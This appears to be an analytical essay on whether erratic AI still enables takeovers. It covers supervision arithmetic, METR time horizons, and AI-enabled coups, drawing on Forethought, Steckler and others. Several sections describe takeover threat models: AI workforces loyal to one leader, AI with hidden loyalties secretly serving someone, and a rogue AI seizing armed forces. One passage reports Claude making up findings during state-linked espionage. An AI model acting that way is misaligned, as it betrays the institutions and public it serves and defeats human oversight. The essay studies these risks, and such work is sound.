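Let f be the probability that an attempt fails, here 6.7%, and m the share of failures that the check misses. An attempt can succeed, fail unnoticed, or be caught failing and retried. The probability that a task eventually ends in an unnoticed failure is therefore fm / (1 − f(1 − m)). If checks miss 5% of failures, that probability is about 0.36%, and all 100 tasks succeed about 70% of the time.

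| Failures that checks miss | Chance that the project succeeds | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 103 |
| 20% | 24% | 106 |
| 5% | 70% | 107 |
| 1% | 93% | 107 |

An AI that would almost certainly fail on its own can thus be very useful under supervision. Better checks raise the project's chance of success from 3% to 93%, though the number of checks hardly changes. Supervision saves time only if the checks are short enough. At ten minutes each, 107 checks take the supervisor about 18 hours, much less than the 100 hours needed to do the work by hand. At an hour each, they take 107 hours, which is longer than doing the work by hand.

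The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that people can undo mistakes. It also assumes that checks never reject good work and that tasks which pass separately also work together. Researchers can test some of these assumptions against data on real AI systems.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The research organisation METR gives AI agents software tasks that skilled people have also attempted. It uses the results to estimate each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and an AI often finishes them much faster than a person does.

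Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. If the rate is constant, the 50% horizon is a half-life and the 80% horizon is about a third as long. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them can spoil the result, and that agents were then poor at recovering from mistakes.

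Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve. For an AI with a 10-hour horizon, Hamilton's curve gives a 2^(−(t/10)^k) probability of success on a task of t hours. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in the half-life model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so the AI does worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than 10 hours and better on longer ones. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6.

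But METR's curve compares different tasks, which can be misleading. Suppose an AI has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It will complete about 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. Its failure rate would seem to fall steeply, although it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like Hamilton's is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

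Zhao instead looks at how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, the results are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, given several assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer data set, nine of ten leading models gave the same result, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people. Another explanation is that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for humans. Zhao's median estimates of k for leading models are about 1.9 and 2.6 in the two data sets, far above 0.6.

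The supervision arithmetic comes out as follows for three values of k, if all the tasks are equally hard:

| Failure rate during a task | 100 hours unsupervised | Supervised, checks miss 5% | Supervised, checks miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 6% | 39% | 83% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.1% | 70% | 93% |
| Rising (k = 2) | practically 0% | 97% | 99% |

Supervision helps in every case, so the main result does not depend on how the dispute about k is resolved. The dispute does affect how confident we should be in any particular figure.

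Splitting tasks into smaller ones is not always worthwhile. Drew Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Someone who split half-hour tasks into five-minute ones would therefore have six times as many results to check, each about as likely to be wrong as before.

Splitting a project into pieces is also work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Such a project may not divide into a hundred separate pieces.

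### When the AI fails at the same task every time

Retrying helps when failures are random, but many are not. METR describes a GPT-5-based agent, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempting tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

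Suppose the AI always fails at seven of the sports-hall project's tasks and always succeeds at the other 93, so its average success rate per task is still 93%. If checks miss 5% of failures and a person takes over a task as soon as a check finds a failure, the project again succeeds about 70% of the time, but the person has to do nearly seven hours of skilled work. If the AI gets three attempts at each task before the person takes over, the project succeeds only 34% of the time, because each failed attempt is another chance for faulty work to pass the check. With unlimited retries, faulty work would eventually pass on all seven tasks.

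So a principal with an AI workforce would also need some people who can do what the AI can't, or a different AI with different weaknesses. Such an AI may become harder to find, because Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve. For the same reason, AI checkers may miss mistakes they would have made themselves.

A miss rate of 5% may be optimistic for long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. This gives a rough idea of the miss rate, which is the share of failures that go undetected. If the AI really succeeded in half of its attempts, the automatic scoring accepted about 19% of its failures. At that rate, the 100-hour project would succeed about a quarter of the time. Human reviewers did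 catch these failures, but their reviews add to the work of supervision.

### How reliable are current systems?

A half-life of 10 hours was realistic for the best models in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

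METR has since added longer tasks, and in November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's account of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

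With a half-life of 40 hours and a constant failure rate, an AI would complete the 100-hour project on its own about 18% of the time. If the supervisor divided the project into 100 one-hour tasks and used checks that miss 5% of failures, it would succeed 92% of the time. Ten tasks of ten hours would lower the success rate only to 91% and require about 12 checks instead of about 100. Each check would take longer and might miss more failures, but longer horizons could still save much human attention, which is likely to be the scarcest resource for a principal who directs thousands of AI systems.

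These figures come from tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Progress has been slower on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work is harder both to do and to check, and both problems weaken supervision.

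Ordinary office work also seems to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

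If the half-life on such work were only one hour, half of all one-hour attempts would fail. The supervised 100-hour project would then need nearly 200 checks. It would succeed less than 1% of the time if the checks missed 5% of failures, and 37% of the time if they missed 1%. Anyone who claims that a human could run a long plan with AI labour should therefore say what kind of work the plan involves, because a horizon measured on software tasks doesn't transfer to work such as persuading a parliament.

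### Projects that people have directed

The clearest successes are in software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude for 11 days while it translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read, so most of the checking had to be automatic.

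*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports a similar project at GitHub. In about three and a half months, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer directed most of the work, with a team in support. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

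In both projects people supplied the goal, and the work was unusually easy to supervise. A rewrite starts with a working program, so the engineer can compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's and throw away whatever fails. Most political and commercial plans have no working original to compare results against.

Running a business is closer to such a plan. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying fees over a long period. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. None of the decisions was difficult, but no supervisor was there to notice the first mistake before the model acted on it again. Newer models run such businesses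 much more steadily.

A case of misuse shows how people and AI can divide a hostile project. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, so its claims needed checking. Only a few of the attempts succeeded.

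A low success rate was acceptable because the attempts were largely separate and the group did not need all of them to work. Similarly, someone who sends out thirty job applications, each with an independent 10% chance of an offer, has a 96% chance of getting at least one. But repetition makes up for unreliability only while the attempts can continue, and the espionage campaign left traces that allowed Anthropic to discover it and close the accounts.

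### Which plans tolerate error

An unreliable AI is most useful for work that a principal can divide into parts, check easily and repeat. Software fits this description well, as does much of the analysis and drafting done in government offices. For such work, the AI's errors mainly increase the resources needed to finish. A principal with plenty of computing power can run extra attempts, though checking them well may still take a lot of effort.

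Some plans need every part to work at the same time. Suppose a live television broadcast depends on twenty one-hour jobs, and an AI with a half-life of 10 hours does them all. Without checks, there is a 25% chance that everything works when the broadcast starts. If the producers rehearse and fix the faults they find, and the rehearsal misses 5% of faults, the chance rises to 93%. When a realistic rehearsal is impossible, the AI's full error rate applies.

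Secrecy makes checking harder, because every outside reviewer is another person who might object or talk. It also rules out most trials under real conditions. And if a failed attempt alerts opponents, the next one is harder, so retries can't be treated as independent.

An irreversible action cannot be retried. Hägele and colleagues warn that, for this reason, combining several attempts may be impractical when an AI acts in the world. A principal could still have several systems recommend an action and go ahead only if they agree, but this does not protect against a mistake they all make.

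For such actions a principal would want a success rate of 99% or more, and nobody has measured AI systems well at that level. With a half-life of 10 hours, an AI reaches 99% only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes if its failure rate is constant, or about half a minute if k is 0.6. Ord considers the horizons at this level deeply uncertain, because curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of twenty.

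A sudden seizure of power would be secret, simultaneous and hard to reverse at its decisive moment, so execution errors are a reason to doubt that current AI could reliably carry one out. They are a weaker reason to doubt that AI could do the preparation, much of which could be ordinary work that can be divided into smaller tasks. They also don't show that people would do better, since human success rates fall as tasks get longer too. In METR's early data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Governments and armies have always worked through unreliable people, and whether AI could replace soldiers and officials depends on more than its error rate.

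Execution errors offer the least protection against a gradual concentration of power. A leader who weakens one institution at a time can see what each step achieves, correct mistakes and try again the following year, as long as the failures do not force the leader out of office.

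## Whose cooperation does the human still need?

A leader with a long-term plan and a capable AI still depends on people who can refuse to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. This dependence spreads some power through society, regardless of the constitution. If AI systems could do all of that work, a ruler would no longer have to win these people over.

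### How refusal limits a ruler

Soldiers who seize a state can still lose it if everyone else stops cooperating. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. The soldiers had the weapons, but they needed the rest of society to make the country function, and they belonged to that society themselves.

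Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how soldiers choose sides in a coup. Few of them want to fight each other and most want to end up on the winning side, so each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. In an established democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, and military coups are very rare.

Elected leaders who remove the checks on their own power one at a time have had more success. Davidson calls this an executive coup and considers Venezuela the best example, since it was a healthy democracy for decades and had become authoritarian by 2020. The leader needs a broad coalition and has to justify each step in terms its members can accept. Staff who needed no persuading would let the leader take bolder steps. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that human limitations still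 constrained earlier expansions of American presidents' power, and that AI removes those constraints.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the check could weaken. Suppose a minister wants to bury an embarrassing audit of a new railway. The job passes through 100 officials, and each has an independent 3% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. The chance that all of them go along is 0.97^100, or about 5%. If AI systems that always obey replace some of the officials, the minister's chances improve:

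| Officials still involved | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 0 | 100% |

The AI might also refuse, if its developer has trained it to. But 90 copies of one model will probably all give the same answer to the same request, so they provide only one chance of refusal. There was a 94% chance that at least one of the 90 officials they replaced would refuse. To be as strong a check, the model would have to refuse such requests 94% of the time.

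Real officials do not decide independently. Fear can keep a whole department from objecting, and one resignation can prompt others. Still, replacing most of these officials with AI would remove much of their check on a ruler long before the last one left.

Ordinary workers have a similar kind of influence, even if no ruler ever gives them an unlawful order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed human participation to thrive. They expect competition to push decision-makers to replace people with AI, even if nobody involved seeks power. A later ruler would govern people with little left to withhold, because a strike achieves little if machines already do the strikers' jobs.

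### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup more likely. They make very different demands on the AI.

| Risk factor | Goal coherence needed | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| A workforce loyal to one leader | No long-term goal, but a steady habit of putting the leader's orders first | Moderate for office work that people can check, very high for armed force |
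| Hidden loyalties | High | Very high |
| Exclusive access to powerful capabilities | None | Moderate, if the people with access can check the results |

An AI workforce is *singularly loyal* if it obeys one person or a small group even when the law or the rest of the institution requires something else. It doesn't need a long-term goal of its own to do this, but it does need to respond consistently when instructions conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, such robots would carry out illegal orders. If they were also erratic, they might obey the head of state one day and a court the next, so a head of state planning to defy the court could not rely on them.

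Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be unquestioningly loyal to leaders by default, since many people will press for systems that respect the law. But leaders have legitimate authority and can ask for obedience without revealing what else they plan to do with it. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is. In a war or other emergency, officials may deploy systems before anyone has worked this out.

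AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, secretly serving someone other than the institution they appear to work for. Doubts about AI coherence count most against this possibility, because the system would have to stick to its concealed aim in every situation.

*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much stronger AI than everyone else. This can give them an advantage even if the AI has no goals of its own and isn't very reliable in absolute terms. An adviser who is right 60% of the time helps one side in a political struggle if the other side's adviser is right 50% of the time, but gives neither side an advantage if both use the same one.

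Forethought gives several reasons why access might narrow. Training runs are becoming too expensive for all but a few organisations, governments may merge the leading projects for security, and a company whose AI can do AI research may get far ahead of its rivals. Access could also narrow within a company if AI replaces the researchers who now need to use its best models, leaving only senior leaders with access.

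Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as within a few months of one another, but considers the situation extremely precarious if AI starts to accelerate AI research. If capabilities double every two years, a company with a three-month lead is only about 9% ahead. If they double every month, it is eight times as capable as its nearest rival.

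### If the AI is weaker or erratic

Forethought assumes both AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in 2025 that all three risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems then available, and that companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

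Having many copies of an AI is less useful if they make mistakes, because someone has to check their work. Suppose a government has a million AI workers, each producing one result a day that takes ten minutes to check. Checking every result would take nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour days. If the AI improves until only one result in a hundred needs a check, about 210 people are enough. A ruler with unreliable AI therefore still needs much of the human cooperation he or she hoped to avoid. The people who check the work see what the system is doing, and they can object or tell others.

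A ruler might let other AI systems do the checking, at the price of missing the mistakes that all the systems make.

But the AI's errors are a poor substitute for human refusal. An AI that fails at 5% of its tasks fails at lawful and unlawful ones alike, and the ruler can try again. A soldier who won't fire on a crowd refuses that particular order, for a reason that other soldiers may share.

With weaker AI systems, the most plausible danger is a ruler who still needs many people to cooperate, but fewer than before. Forethought notes that loyal AI in government could help with surveillance, censorship and propaganda even if no army uses it. Much of this is office work, where the people in charge can tolerate occasional mistakes that harm others.

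### Replacing disloyal subordinates

Autocrats have a reason of their own to want AI staff. A capable general can win wars but is also well placed to start a coup, so autocrats often prefer mediocre people who depend on them. As a result, the state governs badly and copes poorly with crises. Political scientists call this the *loyalty-competence trade-off*.

Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, discusses a *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. They argue that autocrats can use AI to escape the trade-off by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

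China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials it monitored pushed back, and local governments began to withdraw the system in 2019, probably because it worked too well for them to tolerate. The case suggests that finding disloyal or corrupt staff does little for a ruler who still needs them.

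Replacing officials with AI would avoid this difficulty. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are statements of intent, and neither shows that AI can do the work.

Gunitsky and Schneier expect such plans to disappoint because AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them. A ruler can't judge the engineers' work, yet depends on it to learn what is happening in the country. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder. Russia already treats its computer specialists with care. When they began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from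 conscription and subsidised their mortgages.

Most autocracies also have to rent their best AI from abroad. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' flagship data centre. Gunitsky points out how easily such access can end. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

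This is a good argument that automation won't make autocrats safe, but a weaker one that it won't make them more powerful, because the engineers threaten the ruler in a different way from the officials they replace. An engineer can betray the ruler to a rival, as the praetorians did, without helping the public. Ten well-paid engineers are also less likely than 100 officials to include someone who refuses on principle. In the railway example, cutting the number of people from 100 to ten raised the minister's chances from 5% to 74%, although each of the ten had far more opportunity to do harm.

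The argument also depends on how long AI systems will need human engineers. Gunitsky says they will need them for the foreseeable future, but a prominent AI researcher told him that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Forethought likewise expects AI to take over AI development eventually. If that happens, an autocrat with his own AI industry could do without the engineers, but one who rents AI from abroad would still depend on his supplier.

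### Watching a whole population

Rulers also need most citizens to tolerate them, and AI can help find those who won't. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) questions whether it can do so without error, and describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a threshold for calling someone risky. A low threshold catches innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents.

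The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are organising serious opposition. A system that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so more than 99% of its suspects are innocent. With a higher threshold, the system might wrongly flag only 0.01% of the others but catch just 40% of the organisers. It would then flag about 1,400 people, 1,000 of them innocent, and miss 600 organisers.

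Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more data and better engineering will not remove the dilemma. Citizens adapt to surveillance, for instance by using coded language, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. The Chinese government therefore swings between tightening and sudden loosening, a pattern Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of the zero-covid policy in December 2022, after nearly three years of strict controls and a wave of protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper.

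That case shows that a backlash can force a government to retreat, but it is an imperfect test of prediction by AI, since the lockdowns applied to whole districts as well as to people singled out by a system. Greater accuracy could also ease the dilemma without removing it. If the system in the example caught 90% of the organisers and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of everyone else, it would produce about 1,900 suspects, nearly half of them organisers. False alarms also matter more to a ruler who needs the people they harm. A government that relies on its citizens' work and taxes has more to lose from angering 100,000 of them than one that relies on oil or, some day, on AI.

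Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, see gains on both sides. AI lets security services sift through messages, bank records and camera footage faster and more cheaply, and as costs have fallen, poorer states have become able to afford such tools. On the index they cite, average digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They consider AI a big factor in the rise, but the index also covers censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, so it doesn't isolate AI's contribution.

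Citizens have used digital technology against their rulers too. Protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh organised with smartphones and social media and forced their leaders from office. In 2025 Davidson named Hungary as perhaps the best recent example of democratic backsliding, but Hungarian voters have since removed their powerful incumbent. Feldstein and Joshi credit this partly to people who exposed corruption and opened channels of communication outside the state-controlled media.

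These cases are better evidence about phones and independent media than about AI, but they do show that leaders who have weakened many checks can still lose power if elections and mass protest still work. Whether AI helps governments or protesters more probably depends on who has the better systems. A government can link its own databases and use police to act on the results, while a protest movement using the same language model has neither the records nor the police.

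### Seizing an army and already commanding one

A rogue AI and a head of state differ most when it comes to armed force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, argues that an AI is unlikely to overthrow a government by military means. He thinks people who predict this underestimate how physical an army is.

An AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or get the armed forces to stand down. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its equipment, guard it physically and keep it off the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

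An army could change this by handing its weapons over to AI, but Steckler expects that to be slow. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the reasons into eight groups, including technical problems, institutional culture, factories, testing and oversight. The U.S. Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Even in Ukraine, where AI guidance has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew.

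Software spreads much faster. According to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), the American military's internal generative AI platform reached 1.7 million active users in about six months. Steckler himself cites an official's estimate that AI raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 to 5,000 a day. People still take part in these decisions, but unless the number of people grew just as fast, each decision gets less human attention. A person with only a few seconds to approve a recommendation is poorly placed to refuse it.

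Steckler's obstacles look different if the would-be ruler already commands the army:

| Obstacle | For a rogue AI | For a head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The AI must have a goal that leads it to seek power | Some leaders have one |
| Authority | The AI has none, so it must gain control of people or machines | Soldiers already follow the leader's lawful orders |
| Weapons that need human crews | The AI can't use them without people | The crews can use them, but may refuse unlawful orders |
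| Slow development and testing of autonomous weapons | Keeps the AI dependent on people | Keeps the leader dependent on soldiers |
| Limited factory capacity | Prevents the AI from building its own forces quickly | Delays new weapons, but the leader already has an arsenal |
| A legislature that controls budgets and oversight | Can keep AI out of critical roles | Can restrain the leader, where it is independent |

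Lack of motive and lack of authority are obstacles only for the AI. The remaining obstacles, such as slow procurement, constrain a head of state mainly by keeping humans in the armed forces, and those humans restrain the leader only if they are willing to refuse orders. American military personnel probably are. Davidson told AXRP that they are very much opposed to breaking the law, and that a president would find it hard to get their active help with an executive coup. Slow procurement would protect the public much less in a country where officers owe their careers to the ruler.

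A leader would not have to automate a whole army, either. Forethought points out that small parts of an army have carried out successful coups when the rest stood aside. Steckler observes that most of the American arsenal will need human crews for years. This is therefore stronger evidence against a takeover by a rogue AI, which would have to overcome all those crews, than against one by a leader, who needs only some of them to help and the others to do nothing.

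Steckler grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable but argues that they are unlikely to all fall. This reasoning works best if the obstacles are independent. If five independent obstacles each have a 50% chance of falling, the chance that all five fall is about 3%. But Steckler's Carnegie paper concludes that a total war with a rival such as China would lower most of the obstacles at once. Suppose such a war has a 20% chance of happening, and each obstacle has a 90% chance of falling if it happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each obstacle still has a 50% chance of falling overall, but the chance that all five fall rises to about 13%.

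Cotra writes that even without a war, each country may come to rely wholly on military AI because its rivals do. Steckler and Cotra disagree mainly about how fast this would happen. The speed matters to a head of state because a slow transition gives legislatures and officers time to decide whom the machines will obey.

### Company leaders and heads of government

Unlike a head of state, a company leader starts without an army or police and faces a government that has both. This difference shapes the most detailed estimates so far, which come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay for Forethought's newsletter. The essay puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for only about 8 of those percentage points, because the company's government can see it becoming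 too powerful and has the means to stop it.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. In the second route, the leader has authority and the company has the best AI, and each lacks what the other has. Their alliance also removes the company's main obstacle, because the government that should have stopped it is now its partner.

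The numbers are one author's judgement, combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. The ranking of the routes is more persuasive than the numbers because readers can examine the reason for it. The ranking could still be wrong if a company's lead grew faster than its government noticed, the possibility that worries Cotra.

All the figures also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people in control of it intend. Someone who sees a 50% chance that both conditions hold should count the estimate as about 12 percentage points of overall risk, and would need a separate estimate for the other half of cases. If AI remains erratic, the chance that 25 people could run the world without anyone else's help should be much lower than 23%. It should fall most for company leaders, who would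 need machines to do the work of soldiers and officials they don't have, and least for a head of government whose human staff are still willing to obey.

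## Sort the conclusions by what happens to each

Takeover arguments support several conclusions, from the claim that one side could overpower everyone else to the claim that everyone dies. Some of these depend heavily on a coherent AI and others hardly at all, though people tend to accept or reject them together. To sort them, we can ask what the AI's coherence contributed to each conclusion, whether a human principal can contribute the same thing, and what new premise the argument then needs.

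The table shows what happens to each of seven conclusions if the AI has no long-term goal of its own. "Stands" means that the conclusion loses no support, though it may still be false for other reasons.

| Conclusion | What coherence contributed | Can a human contribute it? | New premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive strategic advantage is possible | Nothing | No need | One principal has far better access to AI than everyone else | Stands |
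| A small group or one state seizes control | An aim, and persistence in it | Yes | Someone with access tries, and others fail to stop it | Shifts to misuse and power concentration |
| Almost any advanced AI would seek power | The step from "power is useful" to "the AI seeks it" | Only particular people can | Some people with access want that much power | Fails as stated |
| A takeover comes without warning | Years of concealment by a system that needs no accomplices | Partly | Everyone who knows keeps quiet | Weakens |
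| Rule becomes permanent | A goal that neither changes nor dies | For a lifetime at most | Something reliably enforces the founder's wishes afterwards | Partly shifts |
| An indifferent AI wipes out humanity | A goal pursued without limit | Hardly ever | Someone causes mass death, and no survivors recover | Mostly fails, leaving war and atrocity |
| People lose influence by degrees, with nobody planning it | Nothing | No need | Nobody reverses the process | Stands |

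### A decisive advantage

One side can lead the other in capability whether or not either side's AI has goals. Even a side whose AI often fails can be far ahead if the other side's AI fails more.

The serious doubts concern the size of the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could cripple a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still answer with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear nuclear retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against a nuclear power, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how other governments might react to an American lead in AI, considers it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. That paper's definition also requires that the holder be able to keep the advantage indefinitely, which the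 usual definition does not. Permanence is safer to treat as a separate question, because evidence that a state could soon win a war does not show that it could stay in power for a century.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals with today's systems, but not against rivals only slightly behind. Catching up is also easier than leading, since a follower can use the leader's models. A rival may also be able to steal AI it can't build, because AI companies are generally believed to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined operations of well-resourced states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

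These doubts matter less if AI greatly speeds up its own development. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that capability would then grow faster than exponentially, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. For example, suppose a project's capability is inversely proportional to the number of months left until some date, and a rival follows the same path three months later. Thirty months before the date, the leader is 10% ahead. Three months before it, the leader is twice as capable, and a week before it, about 14 times as capable. No real project could follow this curve to the end. *Against racing to AGI* treats it as a key uncertainty whether each improvement would make the next one harder to find.

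A rival who sees such a lead developing may also act before it is decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent an adversary from gaining the power to destroy its sovereignty. So trying to gain a decisive advantage could be very dangerous even if nobody succeeds.

### Control by a small group or one state

This conclusion survives as a different kind of problem, because a human can supply the aim and persistence it needs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate challenge from AI takeover. They criticise the common view that everything depends on alignment, in which people either fail to align AI and permanently lose power to it, or succeed and then use it to solve their other problems.

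Stead and Hobbs define *extreme AI-driven power concentration* as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even against resistance. It may be economic, political or military, or it may be control over what people know and believe.

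Three hypothetical cases fall short of this definition. An AI company earns a tenth of the world's income, but governments can still tax it and break it up, so it has gained power without disempowering the majority. A president uses AI to suspend elections but loses office two years later, before the arrangement becomes entrenched. A dictator takes permanent control of a country with 4% of the world's population, which would be a disaster for the people who live there, but most of humanity would still be outside the dictator's reach. 80,000 Hours observes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, so a successful coup in one country might still be a long way from extreme power concentration.

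The new premise about access is easiest to support for hardware. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these companies sell their chips and rent out their computers to many customers, including one another's competitors. The figures show that a few companies or governments could narrow access if they chose to, not that anyone has an exclusive lead now.

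Most cases of this kind would be misuse, because somebody intends the result. But Stead and Hobbs also include a country or laboratory that gains its lead gradually, and its leaders might not decide to use that lead against anyone until they already have it.

### Who would seek that much power?

The claim that almost any advanced AI would seek power fares worst. Without coherence, power can still be useful for each task an AI performs, but that gives no reason to expect the AI to pursue power steadily across tasks. Having a human set the long-term goals doesn't restore the claim, because it was about nearly all capable agents and a human is only one agent.

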